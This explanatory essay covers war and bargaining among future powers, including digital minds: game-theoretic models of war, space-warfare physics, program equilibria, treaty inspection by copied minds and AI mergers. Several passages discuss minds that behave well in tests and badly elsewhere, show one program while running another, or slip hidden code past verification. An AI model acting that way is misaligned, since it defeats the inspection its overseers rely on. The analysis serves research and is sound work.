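Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 100, A would win a war with 60% probability, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. This range is 20 wide because the two sides' losses from fighting add up to 20.

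Hidden information can eliminate the range of settlements both sides would accept. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 70%, A will demand at least 50 and B at least 60, which together exceed what there is to divide. They could settle if they showed each other what they knew, but that may be dangerous. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might make its nuclear forces easier to destroy by proving that they could survive a first strike.

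Even powers that know everything about each other can fail to agree because of a commitment problem. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise to 90% before the two sides divide the stake. A could then expect 80 from war, so B can expect at most 20 from a settlement. B can expect 30 by fighting now, so it attacks. A would promise B 35 to prevent this, since war now would leave A with only 50. But A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and B knows this. In general, B attacks if the coming shift in power is worth more than the combined costs of war, as it is here (30 against 20).

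The settlement itself may cause the shift in power. Assadi points out that a country given 60% of the disputed resources may use them to make new demands.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) list several objections to explaining war mainly by hidden information. Uncertainty is too common to explain why only some disputes lead to war. Hidden information also does not easily explain long civil wars, in which the sides have years to learn each other's strength, or the outbreak of war in Europe in 1939. They credit the political scientist Robert Powell with finding that large, rapid shifts in power are a common mechanism behind several kinds of war that earlier writers had treated separately.

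Peace also has a price, because armed rivals have to go on paying for their arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress that a power that cares enough about the future may therefore choose war even with full information, because victory improves its position for a long time. Suppose that two equal powers share an income of 100 a year and each spends 20 on arms, leaving 30. If they fight, neither earns anything for a year. The winner then gets the full 100 every year and needs no arms, while the loser gets nothing. If *δ* is how much a power values next year's income relative to this year's, war has the higher expected value when

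50*δ* > 30, or *δ* > 0.6

If arms cost only 5 a year, the threshold rises to 0.9.

This is the opposite of the result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where minds that cared more about the future cooperated more easily. Cooperation worked there because a cheated partner could retaliate for ever, but here the loser never gets another chance. Digital minds that expected to live indefinitely might care a great deal about the future, so peace among them would be safer if arming took few resources or victory was never final.

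The calculation assumes that both powers are indifferent to risk. Most people aren't, because each extra unit of wealth matters less to them than the last, so they would rather keep half than gamble on all or nothing. Assadi cites AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity should make conflict less appealing for this reason. But Assadi adds that this aversion to risk is a fact about modern human psychology and may change. A power-maximiser, for example, might value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first.

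Selection could make agreement harder still. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) finds that, among small sets of players such as neighbouring countries, the preferences that survive evolution lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that players in a standard equilibrium would accept. In a small population, a player can get ahead by harming a rival as well as by helping itself. If A and B are the only two powers and each cares only about its lead over the other, their equal war costs cancel out, and the range of acceptable settlements in Fearon's example shrinks from 50–70 to the single point 60. With ten powers that each care about their lead over the average of the other nine, the range is 52–68. More centres of power therefore make this kind of spite less rewarding, though they may increase the effort put into arming.

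### Fear and deterrence

Even when a power wants only to be safe, its defensive measures can look like preparations for attack, leading its neighbours to arm in response. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this "security dilemma" in 1978. He argued that it is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Digital minds might find it especially hard to tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack. A power that ran a million copies of a security expert to look for flaws in its own software could use the same copies to look for flaws in everyone else's. A new data centre could hold artists or soldiers, and its owner could switch from one to the other within minutes.

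An essay in the newsletter The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between offence and defence that encouraging defensive technology could improve. Suppose that A has to spend 3 on attacking B for every 1 that B spends on defence, and 6 on defence for every 1 that B spends on attack. Both have a reason to strike first, B because it is good at attacking and A because it is even worse at defending than at attacking. Multiplying the two ratios of attack cost to defence cost gives 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, and a result below 1 means that both sides are better placed to attack than to defend.

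If A fortifies its border until defence costs it no more than attack costs B, the product rises to 3 and both sides do better to defend. But in the essay's example, a third country has held back a biological weapon for fear the disease would spread to its own people. A's new walls would contain the disease, which makes the weapon safer for that country to use. The essay concludes that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation.

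An argument from 2026 focuses more on what each potential attacker expects. An intruder who needs many steps to break into a computer network has to stay hidden through all of them, while the defender needs to notice only one. If each step carries a 10% risk of exposure, a twenty-step attack has an 88% chance of exposure. This reverses the common complaint among network defenders that an attacker has to succeed only once while they have to succeed every time. Applied to states and other powers, this "attacker's dilemma" means that peace doesn't require an overlord as long as every potential attacker expects to lose by attacking. If an attacker would gain 50 from success and lose 100 from exposure, it should expect a net loss once the chance of exposure exceeds a third. Ideally, larger attacks would carry a higher chance of exposure.

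This is a more useful goal than a general advantage for defence, because it can be met even where defences are weak. But it requires that others can catch and hurt attackers. Large human conspiracies often leak, whereas a superorganism preparing an attack might have no member willing to expose it. A superintelligent power might secretly build weapons underground or in space, invent a weapon that nobody had thought to look for, and keep backups beyond the reach of retaliation. Most powers must also respond to incentives, and a few may attack out of spite or by mistake.

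Vanderschraaf's *War or peace?* (2006) distinguishes moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, from dominators, who most want to exploit others. According to a survey by Powell and Stringham (2009), *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, his simulations settled into peace when everyone was inclined to cooperate, but even a small number of aggressors led to a war of all against all. Agents who couldn't tell whom they were dealing with learned to treat everyone as an enemy. Vanderschraaf suggests that peace might be possible if agents could discover one another's motives. Digital minds that could inspect each other would be in a better position, though a dominator that had learned to pass inspection would also benefit.

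Experimental evidence from people supports the same conclusion about incentives. Powell and Stringham describe a laboratory study by Carter and Anderton in which one player could produce or defend, and a second player saw that choice and could then produce or attack. The outcome depended on how effective attack was compared with defence.

### What changes when the powers are digital

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Theorizing about conflict*, argues that whether parties fight or settle depends on their preferences, opportunities and perceptions, all of which digital life could change.

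The ability to put stolen minds to work favours conquest. A human conqueror can at best force the people already living in a territory to work, but a conqueror of digital minds could copy the most skilled captive a million times and edit the copies to be loyal. Suppose this raises the stake in Fearon's example from 100 to 130 for whoever wins a war. A can then expect 68 from fighting and B 42, which add up to 110, so no division of the original 100 can satisfy both. The powers could get the extra 30 peacefully by licensing copies to one another, but only if the minds agreed. A society that forbids copying minds against their will therefore gives up a gain that an attacker can still take. It should keep the rule for other reasons, but it also needs to prevent attackers from stealing minds successfully.

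To do this, minds could delete themselves on capture and restart from backups elsewhere, leaving the attacker with only empty machines. Minds could also stay encrypted except when running, although whoever controls the hardware may be able to read them while they run. An attacker would also have to worry that a captured mind was a trap. These measures favour peace if they work quickly enough, since an attacker needs to steal only one good copy.

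Shared software also favours conquest, because a single flaw can bring down every power that runs it. Suppose ten powers run different software and each has a 5% chance per century of falling to a fatal flaw. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fall in the same century is about one in ten trillion. If they all run the same software, the chance is 5%, and the society has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten centuries. An attacker can't use a flaw once it is repaired, so a power that finds one has a reason to attack quickly, before negotiating.

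But an attack on shared software may spread back to the attacker, like the disease in The Course Correct's example. A power that moved to unusual software for its own protection could attack everyone else more safely. Software diversity protects a peaceful order best when many powers have it at once, so a gradual and uneven shift towards it might be dangerous.

Backups could make war more or less likely. Settlements are possible because war would harm both sides, and backups reduce that harm by allowing the dead to be restored. If this cut each side's losses from 10 to 2, A would have to receive between 58 and 62, a range of only 4. An expected shift in power of 5 percentage points would then be enough to cause a preventive war. But a power that can recover from a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. A conqueror who can't find every archive also can't be sure that its victory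 is final, which weakens the case for war among patient powers. Backups help prevent war in these ways only if the restored minds would have enough hardware to fight or bargain.

Rapid growth probably makes preventive war more likely. With *m* = 1, A's chance of winning rises from 60% to 90% when its strength relative to B's grows sixfold. If A grows 1% faster than B each year, that rise takes about 180 years, and the two can renegotiate many times. B can take more at first in return for accepting less later. If A grows 1% faster each day, the rise takes about 180 days. But digital minds might also negotiate much faster than humans, so the danger depends on how far power shifts between one agreement and the next. If growth and bargaining sped up equally, the danger would be no greater than before. A sudden breakthrough would be harder to deal with, because it could shift the balance before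 anyone could bargain over it.

Human history includes slower shifts of this kind. Assadi estimates that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that now has 15% to about 95%. A rival coalition with the remaining 5% might still be able to protect itself. Assadi observes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. A similar threat between digital powers, such as the ability to destroy an attacker's data centres, could let small ones survive beside enormous ones, and distance might also protect them.

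Growth could be dangerous even if every power grew at the same rate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe an alternative formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two forces and not on their ratio:

1/(1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*)))

Here *k* measures how much a given difference matters. With *k* = 1, a side with 11 units of force has a 73% chance of beating a side with 10. If both grow tenfold, to 110 and 100, its chance rises to 99.995%. Under the ratio formula with *m* = 1, its chance would be 52% in both cases. Nobody knows which formula would better describe war between digital minds. If differences matter more than ratios, a balance of power that is safe in a small economy could fail in a large one even if nobody broke an agreement.

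Better information may be the change most likely to favour peace. Assadi suggests that artificial minds might be able to share more about their capabilities and intentions than humans can. He also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing anything else, which might let a power show its strength without exposing its secrets. But he thinks it is too early to assume that technology will favour transparency over deception.

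Attacks on software make bargaining particularly hard. A power that has found a fatal flaw in its rival's software can win concessions only if the rival believes the flaw exists, but demonstrating it would help the rival find and repair it. If the power stays silent, the rival will underestimate it and refuse terms that it would have accepted had it known of the flaw.

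## War across interstellar distances

Powers that share a planet can always reach one another, but reaching a power around another star may take too many resources. If defending a settled star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it, many centres of power could last without agreeing on anything, because each would do better to leave the others alone.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Beren Millidge, 2025) works through the physics of an imagined war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are about 2.5 million light years apart. It assumes that each galaxy is filled by a single civilisation that commands nearly all its energy and has nothing useful left to invent, and that nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that the attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain by settling the ruins, though he warns that he isn't a physicist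 and could easily be wrong. He considers lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

### Lasers

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Millidge suggests that an attacker could aim lasers from Dyson spheres all over its galaxy at a spot a few hundred kilometres wide, with a total power of about 10^35 watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so the beam could destroy it in about a thousandth of a second. The victims would get no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

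But a laser beam can't correct its aim in flight. The attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars keep to predictable courses for that long, but a habitat with an engine doesn't have to. Suppose a habitat changes its speed by 10 metres per second, in a random direction, just after the light that the attacker sees has left it. Ignoring gravity, the beam misses by that speed multiplied by the delay:

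| Distance | Delay before the beam arrives | How far the habitat has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Across Earth orbit (40,000 km) | 0.27 seconds | 3 metres |
| Earth to Mars (about 12 light minutes) | 25 minutes | 15 km |
| The Sun to the nearest star (4.2 light years) | 8.5 years | 2.7 million km |
| Andromeda to the Milky Way | 5 million years | A sixth of a light year |

The area the attacker has to search grows with the square of the figure in the last column. The attacker can widen the beam to cover more space, but at these distances the widened beam would only gently warm its target.

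Millidge probably makes the laser sound easier to build than it would be. He writes that an aperture thousands of kilometres across would keep the beam narrow, but he also calculates that a telescope would have to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out a one-kilometre region in Andromeda. The same optics limit a laser of similar wavelength, so focusing it on a 300-kilometre spot at that distance would need an aperture roughly 50 million kilometres wide. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, also objects that he underestimates the difficulty of focusing, though it accepts his main conclusion. A civilisation that can enclose stars might still be able to build such an aperture. If it can't, defenders are safer than Millidge thought.

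### Projectiles

A projectile moving at 90% or 99% of the speed of light needs no explosives, because the impact releases enough energy. It can carry sensors and thrusters. Millidge imagines it surveying the defender's galaxy during the last 10,000 to 100,000 years of its flight and then steering towards a target. This would let it hit the moving habitats that lasers miss.

The defender can make the projectile miss with a small sideways push, without having to destroy it. At 90% of light speed, a projectile one light hour away takes about 4,000 seconds to arrive, so a push of 25 metres per second moves it 100 kilometres off course. The critique's objection is the energy required, about 10^20 joules to push a billion-kilogram projectile this much by burning its surface with a laser. That is about a millionth of the 10^26 joules needed to accelerate the projectile to 90% of light speed.

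Attackers could respond with decoys, and with projectiles that split into swarms as they approach. But each piece has limited fuel for dodging, while a defensive laser powered by a star can keep firing. Millidge thinks the defender has the advantage, although this depends on finding cold, dark objects in time. An attacker that wants the other galaxy's resources also has to land something there, because projectiles can't occupy anything.

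### Invasion fleets

A ship that means to stay must slow down, and a rocket pays heavily for that. The rocket equation gives the ratio of its mass with fuel to its mass without:

*m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(Δ*v*/*u*)

Here Δ*v* is the total change in speed and *u* is the speed of the exhaust. Suppose that a ship travels at 10% of light speed and its exhaust leaves at 5%. It needs a mass ratio of e², or about 7.4, to reach that speed. Stopping requires the same change in speed again, which squares the ratio to e⁴, or about 55. A 1,000-tonne ship needs about 6,400 tonnes of fuel to fly past its target, but about 54,000 tonnes to stop there. The formula is different near light speed, but braking still squares the ratio.

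Lasers at home could accelerate the ship, so it would need to carry fuel only for braking. According to the critique, it might not need that fuel either if it slowed down with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas of space. Stealth is a bigger problem than fuel, because a braking ship gives off exhaust or radiation that defenders could see for thousands of years. The ship is also more fragile than a solid projectile. When it arrives, it faces an industrial civilisation on its home ground, while the ship's own supplies are millions of years away.

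Millidge therefore expects attackers to bombard a galaxy for millions of years before sending small self-replicating probes to build bases in the wreckage. Defenders would have to find nearly all of these probes early, because a base inside the galaxy could fire lasers with a delay of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions.

### The cost of being hard to hit

A civilisation has these advantages only if it has prepared. Millidge recommends taking hydrogen out of stars and distributing it among billions of habitats on irregular orbits, with hidden spare factories and backup copies of minds. Attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". A civilisation that gathers its industry around stars is easy to hit, and a planet is easier still. A young civilisation might therefore lose to a single surprise attack, which could take few enough resources for the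 attacker to gain overall.

Dispersal also has disadvantages for digital minds. A very large mind works fastest when its parts are close together, but keeping them close makes it a better target. A civilisation spread across the Milky Way would have trouble acting as one, since a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Millidge assumes that each galaxy stays united. If factions formed within a galaxy, the distance between galaxies would not protect them from each other.

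### Shorter distances

Millidge limits the strong result to wars between galaxies. He thinks defence has only a small advantage in wars between neighbouring stars or between factions within a galaxy.

Warning times show why. If a projectile travels at a fraction *β* of light speed from *L* light years away, and the defenders see the launch, they have

*L*(1/*β* − 1) years

before it arrives. At 99% of light speed, that is about 25,000 years from Andromeda but only about 15 days from the nearest star. Slowing the projectile to 90% would lengthen the 15 days to more than five months, but the faster projectile needs only about five times as much energy. The common objection that weapons near light speed leave no time to react is therefore weak for galaxies and fairly strong for neighbouring stars.

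In a 2023 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin recalled an argument from the writer Gwern that an attacker could plan in secret and launch an object too fast for its victims to respond. His guest, Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future civilisations, replied that the attacker still has to know where to aim. A planet is an easy target, but a habitat that has drifted 100 metres from its expected position may escape, and a freely moving spacecraft is almost impossible to hit from far away.

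Sandberg thinks safety from war rises and falls as distances grow. Everything in Earth orbit is within easy reach of lasers, missiles and debris. War becomes harder as people spread through space, but once they learn to travel well between stars, each solar system becomes accessible again, and he thinks hostile parties would find it hard to share one. At the scale of a galaxy, wars might take too long to arrange. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe separates civilisations so far that not even light can pass between them.

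### Other ways to attack

Sandberg worries more about information used as a weapon than about explosions. He suggests that the more an attacker knows about a target, the less energy the attack needs. Someone who knows exactly what you believe might win you over with a letter. An attacker who knows less needs an accurate laser, one who knows still less needs a machine gun, and one who knows very little needs a bomb that destroys the neighbourhood. Computer viruses and persuasive ideas might therefore be the most dangerous weapons of the far future. They travel as signals at light speed, need no fuel to brake, and can copy themselves on arrival.

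Millidge leaves such attacks out of his analysis. He expects defence to win in cyber warfare because cryptography strongly favours defenders, and he assumes that constant error correction would keep each civilisation's members from drifting apart under outside influence. But cryptography can only establish who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. The recipient still has to decide whether to believe the message or run any program it contains. A galaxy could refuse all messages, but then it couldn't trade or settle disputes with its neighbours. A universe of isolated galaxies would have many centres and little violence, but it would hardly be a polycentric order, because its members would share no rules.

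Millidge also assumes that the two sides are about equally strong, which makes his argument circular, according to the critique. Wiblin (2026) presented Millidge's analysis in a video, and a reader asked whether a civilisation with a billion-year lead could overwhelm the defences with numbers. If attack hypothetically took five times the resources of defence, a power with more than five times its neighbour's resources could still win. So could six equal powers that combined against a seventh. An attacker that hates its neighbour might also accept the loss and keep up a siege indefinitely.

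Unknown physics could change the result completely. Another of Wiblin's readers thinks the analysis assumes that a civilisation billions of years old would have little more than today's ships, lasers and bullets. Wormholes, for instance, would let an attacker send one small probe and then bring an army through a wormhole, although defenders could move their own forces the same way.

### Defence and the first division

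A reader of *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Carlsmith's talk about power-maximisers, commented that defence has perhaps an 80% chance of being dominant in space, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with little effort. The reader inferred that leaving power-maximisers unrestrained might lose only about 20% of the future's value. The 80% is the reader's own judgement and is not based on a calculation. The reader also conceded that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge attacks, so defending them would take a lot of effort.

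The estimate excludes vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reader thought there was about a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could cause it. Distance would only delay the destruction, except in regions that the expansion of the universe had already put out of reach.

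The step from 80% to 20% is doubtful even without vacuum decay. If defence is strong, whoever arrives first keeps what they take, so speed becomes more valuable. Strong defence may therefore discourage wars of conquest but encourage the race Hanson described, which wastes resources even if nobody attacks.

Once defence becomes strong, it also preserves the existing division of power, however that came about. Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's history if two groups of colonisers arrive at about the same time, after which the winner is very hard to dislodge. Wiblin likewise expects a land grab lasting a few million years to decide almost permanently who owns what. In the two-state model, strong defence would push both *p* and *q* towards zero, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on the starting state. A hundred independent powers could remain independent, but a single ruler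 would also face no outside challenger.

### A race for the Sun

Powers might first divide up sunlight within the solar system, where they aren't light years apart and distance protects them less. Suppose that two powers each build solar collectors in space and use the energy to make more, so that both swarms double every year. If one power starts five years before the other, its swarm stays 32 times larger while both grow. If neither interferes with the other, the first power has about 97% of the sunlight once all of it is claimed. If the swarms double every month, a one-year lead makes the first swarm 4,096 times larger.

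The rival may not notice the swarm in time. If the swarm doubles every year, then ten years before it captures all the Sun's light it captures only about 0.1%, and could be mistaken for a mining business's energy supply. But that is already roughly 20 billion times as much energy as humanity uses today. A power with that much energy could threaten every rival in the solar system with laser beams that arrive within minutes or hours. The two powers also couldn't ignore each other, because collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out. Without an agreement about orbits, each would have a reason to build closer to the Sun until the heat became too great.

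A losing power might try to escape to another star. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at 10% of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as humanity now uses in nine months. If the leader's swarm captured 0.1% of the Sun's light, it could in principle supply enough energy for hundreds of such ships every second. The leader could therefore reach many stars first and attack its rival's ships before they got far away. One power could end up controlling everything within reach before anyone else was far enough away to be safe, perhaps without a large war.

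This outcome isn't inevitable. A swarm is small and fragile at first, so rivals that recognise the danger could stop it or insist on a share. Material shortages could slow the leader while others catch up. Several powers might also start at almost the same time. If swarms double every year, a one-month lead makes one swarm only 6% larger than another. Whether many powers survive this stage therefore depends on how long the leader's head start is compared with its swarm's doubling time.

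Distance might later break up a monopoly that the race had created. A ruler at the Sun would wait 200 years for a reply from a colony 100 light years away. A rebel colony would have the same defensive advantages against the ruler as any other settled system, and one centre of power could split into many independent ones. The ruler would therefore have a strong reason to send only minds whose aims it expected to stay the same long after they were out of its reach.

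## Binding agreements and the merging of agents

Binding promises could prevent the wars that powers start because they fear a rival's growth. Humans find such promises hard to make because nobody can be sure that another person won't change their mind. A digital mind's behaviour depends on its software, which other minds could in principle read. A digital mind might even rewrite itself so that it could not break its word.

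### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how strangers who meet only once can make binding promises by reading each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single meeting, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1.

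In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text first. Both players submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and both players get 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the other program cheats and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Cooperation here doesn't depend on a court or on a later meeting at which to retaliate.

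However, two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The method can also enforce very unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that it can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did, which here is 1. For example, the programs could make B always cooperate while A cheats 60% of the time. A would average 4.2 and B 1.2, but B would get even less by backing out.

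### Agreements between different programs

One extra space in either text would make both sides cheat instead of cooperating. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) repeats an earlier objection that the test is too fragile for practical use. It would work especially badly for digital minds, because two copies that learn different things soon stop being identical. If only exact copies could trust one another, the method would also favour large groups of clones over everyone else.

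*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used mathematical proof instead of comparing the programs' texts. Critch and colleagues study a program of this kind called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit DUPOC as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

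Two DUPOCs can cooperate even though each needs proof that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short version of the argument. Let *P* be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The program's code guarantees that if a proof of *P* exists, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this guarantee can also prove *P*. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and if the length limit is high enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

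CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will cheat. Two CUPODs with generous limits cheat each other, because the same reasoning now applies to the statement that they cheat. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when the two designs meet, DUPOC cheats and CUPOD cooperates. A treaty designer who chose CUPOD because it seems more trusting could therefore cause the conflict they hoped to prevent.

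The limit on proof length matters too. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CUPOD that can consider only ten characters of proof can't prove that a program which always cheats will cheat, though a billion characters would be plenty. Proving anything about a mind as complicated as an upload could take far more, and a DUPOC that reached its limit before finding a proof would cheat that mind.

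The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies what that program does. If both players submit this program, each run starts another until one cooperates outright, and every earlier run then copies that cooperation. If the chance of cooperating outright is 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. A player that always cheats gets 5 in the 5% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, whereas it would get 3 by cooperating.

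This works less well with many centres of power. As *A failed solution to open-source game theory* explains, a program that simulates every opponent starts more runs than it finishes when it has two or more opponents. With a 5% stopping chance and two opponents, each run starts 1.9 others on average, so there are over 370,000 runs at the twentieth level. Each program could instead simulate one opponent picked at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the method to a much wider range of agreements, but shows that it can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can unless all the programs share the same random numbers.

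Powers with secrets might not want to show each other their code. *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* finds that two sides can cooperate even if each sees only a single number measuring how different their programs are. Each cooperates if the number is low enough. If one side makes its program more inclined to cheat, the two programs become less alike, and the other program cheats more in return.

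*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes an early practical test, a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a successor tournament in 2014 instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested language models as players that write and analyse such programs. Digital minds would presumably be much better at analysing code than the 2013 entrants, but the minds they had to analyse would also be much more complicated.

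### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

All these methods fail if a mind can display one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change its behaviour in any way without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players cheat again. Partial inspection can still help. In their simulations, programs could sustain more cooperation when they could learn more about each other.

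Testing a mind's behaviour can't replace reading its code, because a mind can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Tests deter cheating only if the mind can't tell them from real situations. Two powers would therefore need to inspect each other's hardware as well as software, and to know about all of it. Otherwise, a power could let inspectors examine every machine in its capital while it prepared for war in a hidden data centre.

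### Inspectors made from copies

Shulman proposed a way to inspect a rival without reading its secrets or trusting its word. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from a different superorganism. Joint teams of copies from both superorganisms enter each state's territory to observe and test its inhabitants for treaty violations. The inspectors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and they examine its sensor feeds together. Each inspector can independently alert the outside world, so neither side can silence the whole team by corrupting its own members.

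The state under inspection also needs protection from spies. The inspectors' messages out of the country would be short and public, which leaves little room for codes. Both sides would regularly return their inspectors to an earlier saved state, erasing what they had learned. A team that sent one yes-or-no report a day could pass on at most about 36,500 bits in a century, or less than two pages of text. That is too little for the plans of a weapon but enough for a cryptographic key, which might need only 256 bits.

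Human inspectors couldn't work like this, because they remember what they see and their employers can't be sure of their loyalty. But the host still supplies the electricity and the machines, so it could pause the team or feed it false images unless the team controlled its own hardware and could check its sensors independently.

### Deposits, lie detectors and treaty machines

Assadi surveys other technologies that could make agreements easier. AI assistants could help leaders handle complicated negotiations and see where a crisis was heading. He suggests that Germany, Russia and Austria might have avoided the First World War if their leaders had foreseen that it would be a total war rather than a limited one. Reliable lie detection could let leaders prove how determined they are, which they now have to do by taking risks.

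He considers solving the commitment problem with deposits held in escrow, an idea from proposals for environmental treaties. Each side puts up something valuable before the agreement starts and loses it if it breaks the terms. In the earlier example of a war over a stake of 100, a rising power A wanted to promise B a share of 35 but had no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. A could gain at most 35 by breaking the promise, so B could believe it if A stood to lose a deposit worth more than that. The deposit has to be out of A's reach, because a power strong enough to take back the 35 may also be strong enough to take back the deposit. Cryptographic escrow without a central authority already exists, though Assadi notes that people mostly use it for ransomware and other crimes.

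Rivals might also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without further orders from either side. But one side could hide something in the design. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write harmful programs that look harmless, set a problem in which two countries had agreed to use a program that would report only whether an object was a real nuclear weapon. The winner wrote code that looked correct but changed how much of the measurement the program compared, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a weapon. A country could then have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A programming language designed for mathematical verification might have prevented this, but the two sides could still misunderstand what a program they had written together would do.

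Assadi is unconvinced that very advanced AIs would coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, as some writers expect. If such AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be no clearer to them than human brains are to us. But they might redesign themselves to be easier to read, since others would then offer them better deals.

### Replacing two agents with one

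In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs with two companies that want to work together. The companies can trade, which requires them to negotiate and enforce each deal, or merge, which requires them to monitor indefinitely whether employees serve the new firm. AIs could avoid both tasks by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of their own goals, checking it once during construction, and transferring everything they owned to it. Dai thought this check would be much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. This kind of merger doesn't require the AIs to share thoughts or memories, unlike the joining of minds that Sotala and Valpola describe.

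To illustrate what each could gain, suppose agents A and B want different things and share two sites. The first site would produce 10 units of what A wants if used for A's aims, or 4 units of what B wants if used for B's. The second would produce 4 units for A or 10 for B. Each agent starts with half of both sites and spends a fifth of its resources on guarding them.

| Arrangement | A's aims | B's aims |
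|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half of both sites | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| They swap so that each has its better site, but still keep guards | 8 | 8 |
| They merge and give both aims equal weight | 10 | 10 |
| They merge and give A's aims three times the weight of B's | 14 | 0 |

Trade gives both agents the benefits of specialising. Merging also frees the resources used for guards, because nobody is left to guard against. In the last row, B gets nothing, although its aims have a quarter of the total weight, because using the second site for A now counts for 3 × 4 = 12, against 10 for using it for B. B should therefore refuse any weights that would leave it worse off than trading, and both agents need to understand exactly what the weights imply before they give up their independence.

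The formal basis for adding up weighted aims is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. A plan is Pareto optimal if no alternative would be better for one party without being worse for another. When the parties agree about the facts and can choose between plans at random, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their aims. Any agent built to follow a Pareto-optimal plan must therefore behave as if it had a single combined goal. The theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair.

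### Agents that disagree about the facts

Fixed weights no longer work if the parties have different beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives Alice everything when it sees red and Bob everything when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights would carry it out.

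Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal agent acting for several parties must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the agent then observes. Suppose a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who start with equal weights, and Alice thinks the robot is nine times as likely to see red as Bob does. If it sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Dai had suggested averaging the parties' beliefs and aims separately. With equal weights, a robot built that way would halve the cake whatever it saw, and both Alice and Bob would expect less than from a robot that adjusted their weights.

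This result undermines the idea that merging can preserve a balance between the parties over long periods. If Alice and Bob disagreed just as strongly about three such observations and Alice was right each time, her weight would be 729 times Bob's. Bob accepted those odds because he expected to win, but he can't renegotiate once the agent has replaced him. A merger between equals can therefore end up serving only the party whose beliefs were more accurate. The parties could prevent this by guaranteeing each a minimum share, but they would then expect smaller gains from the merger when they signed.

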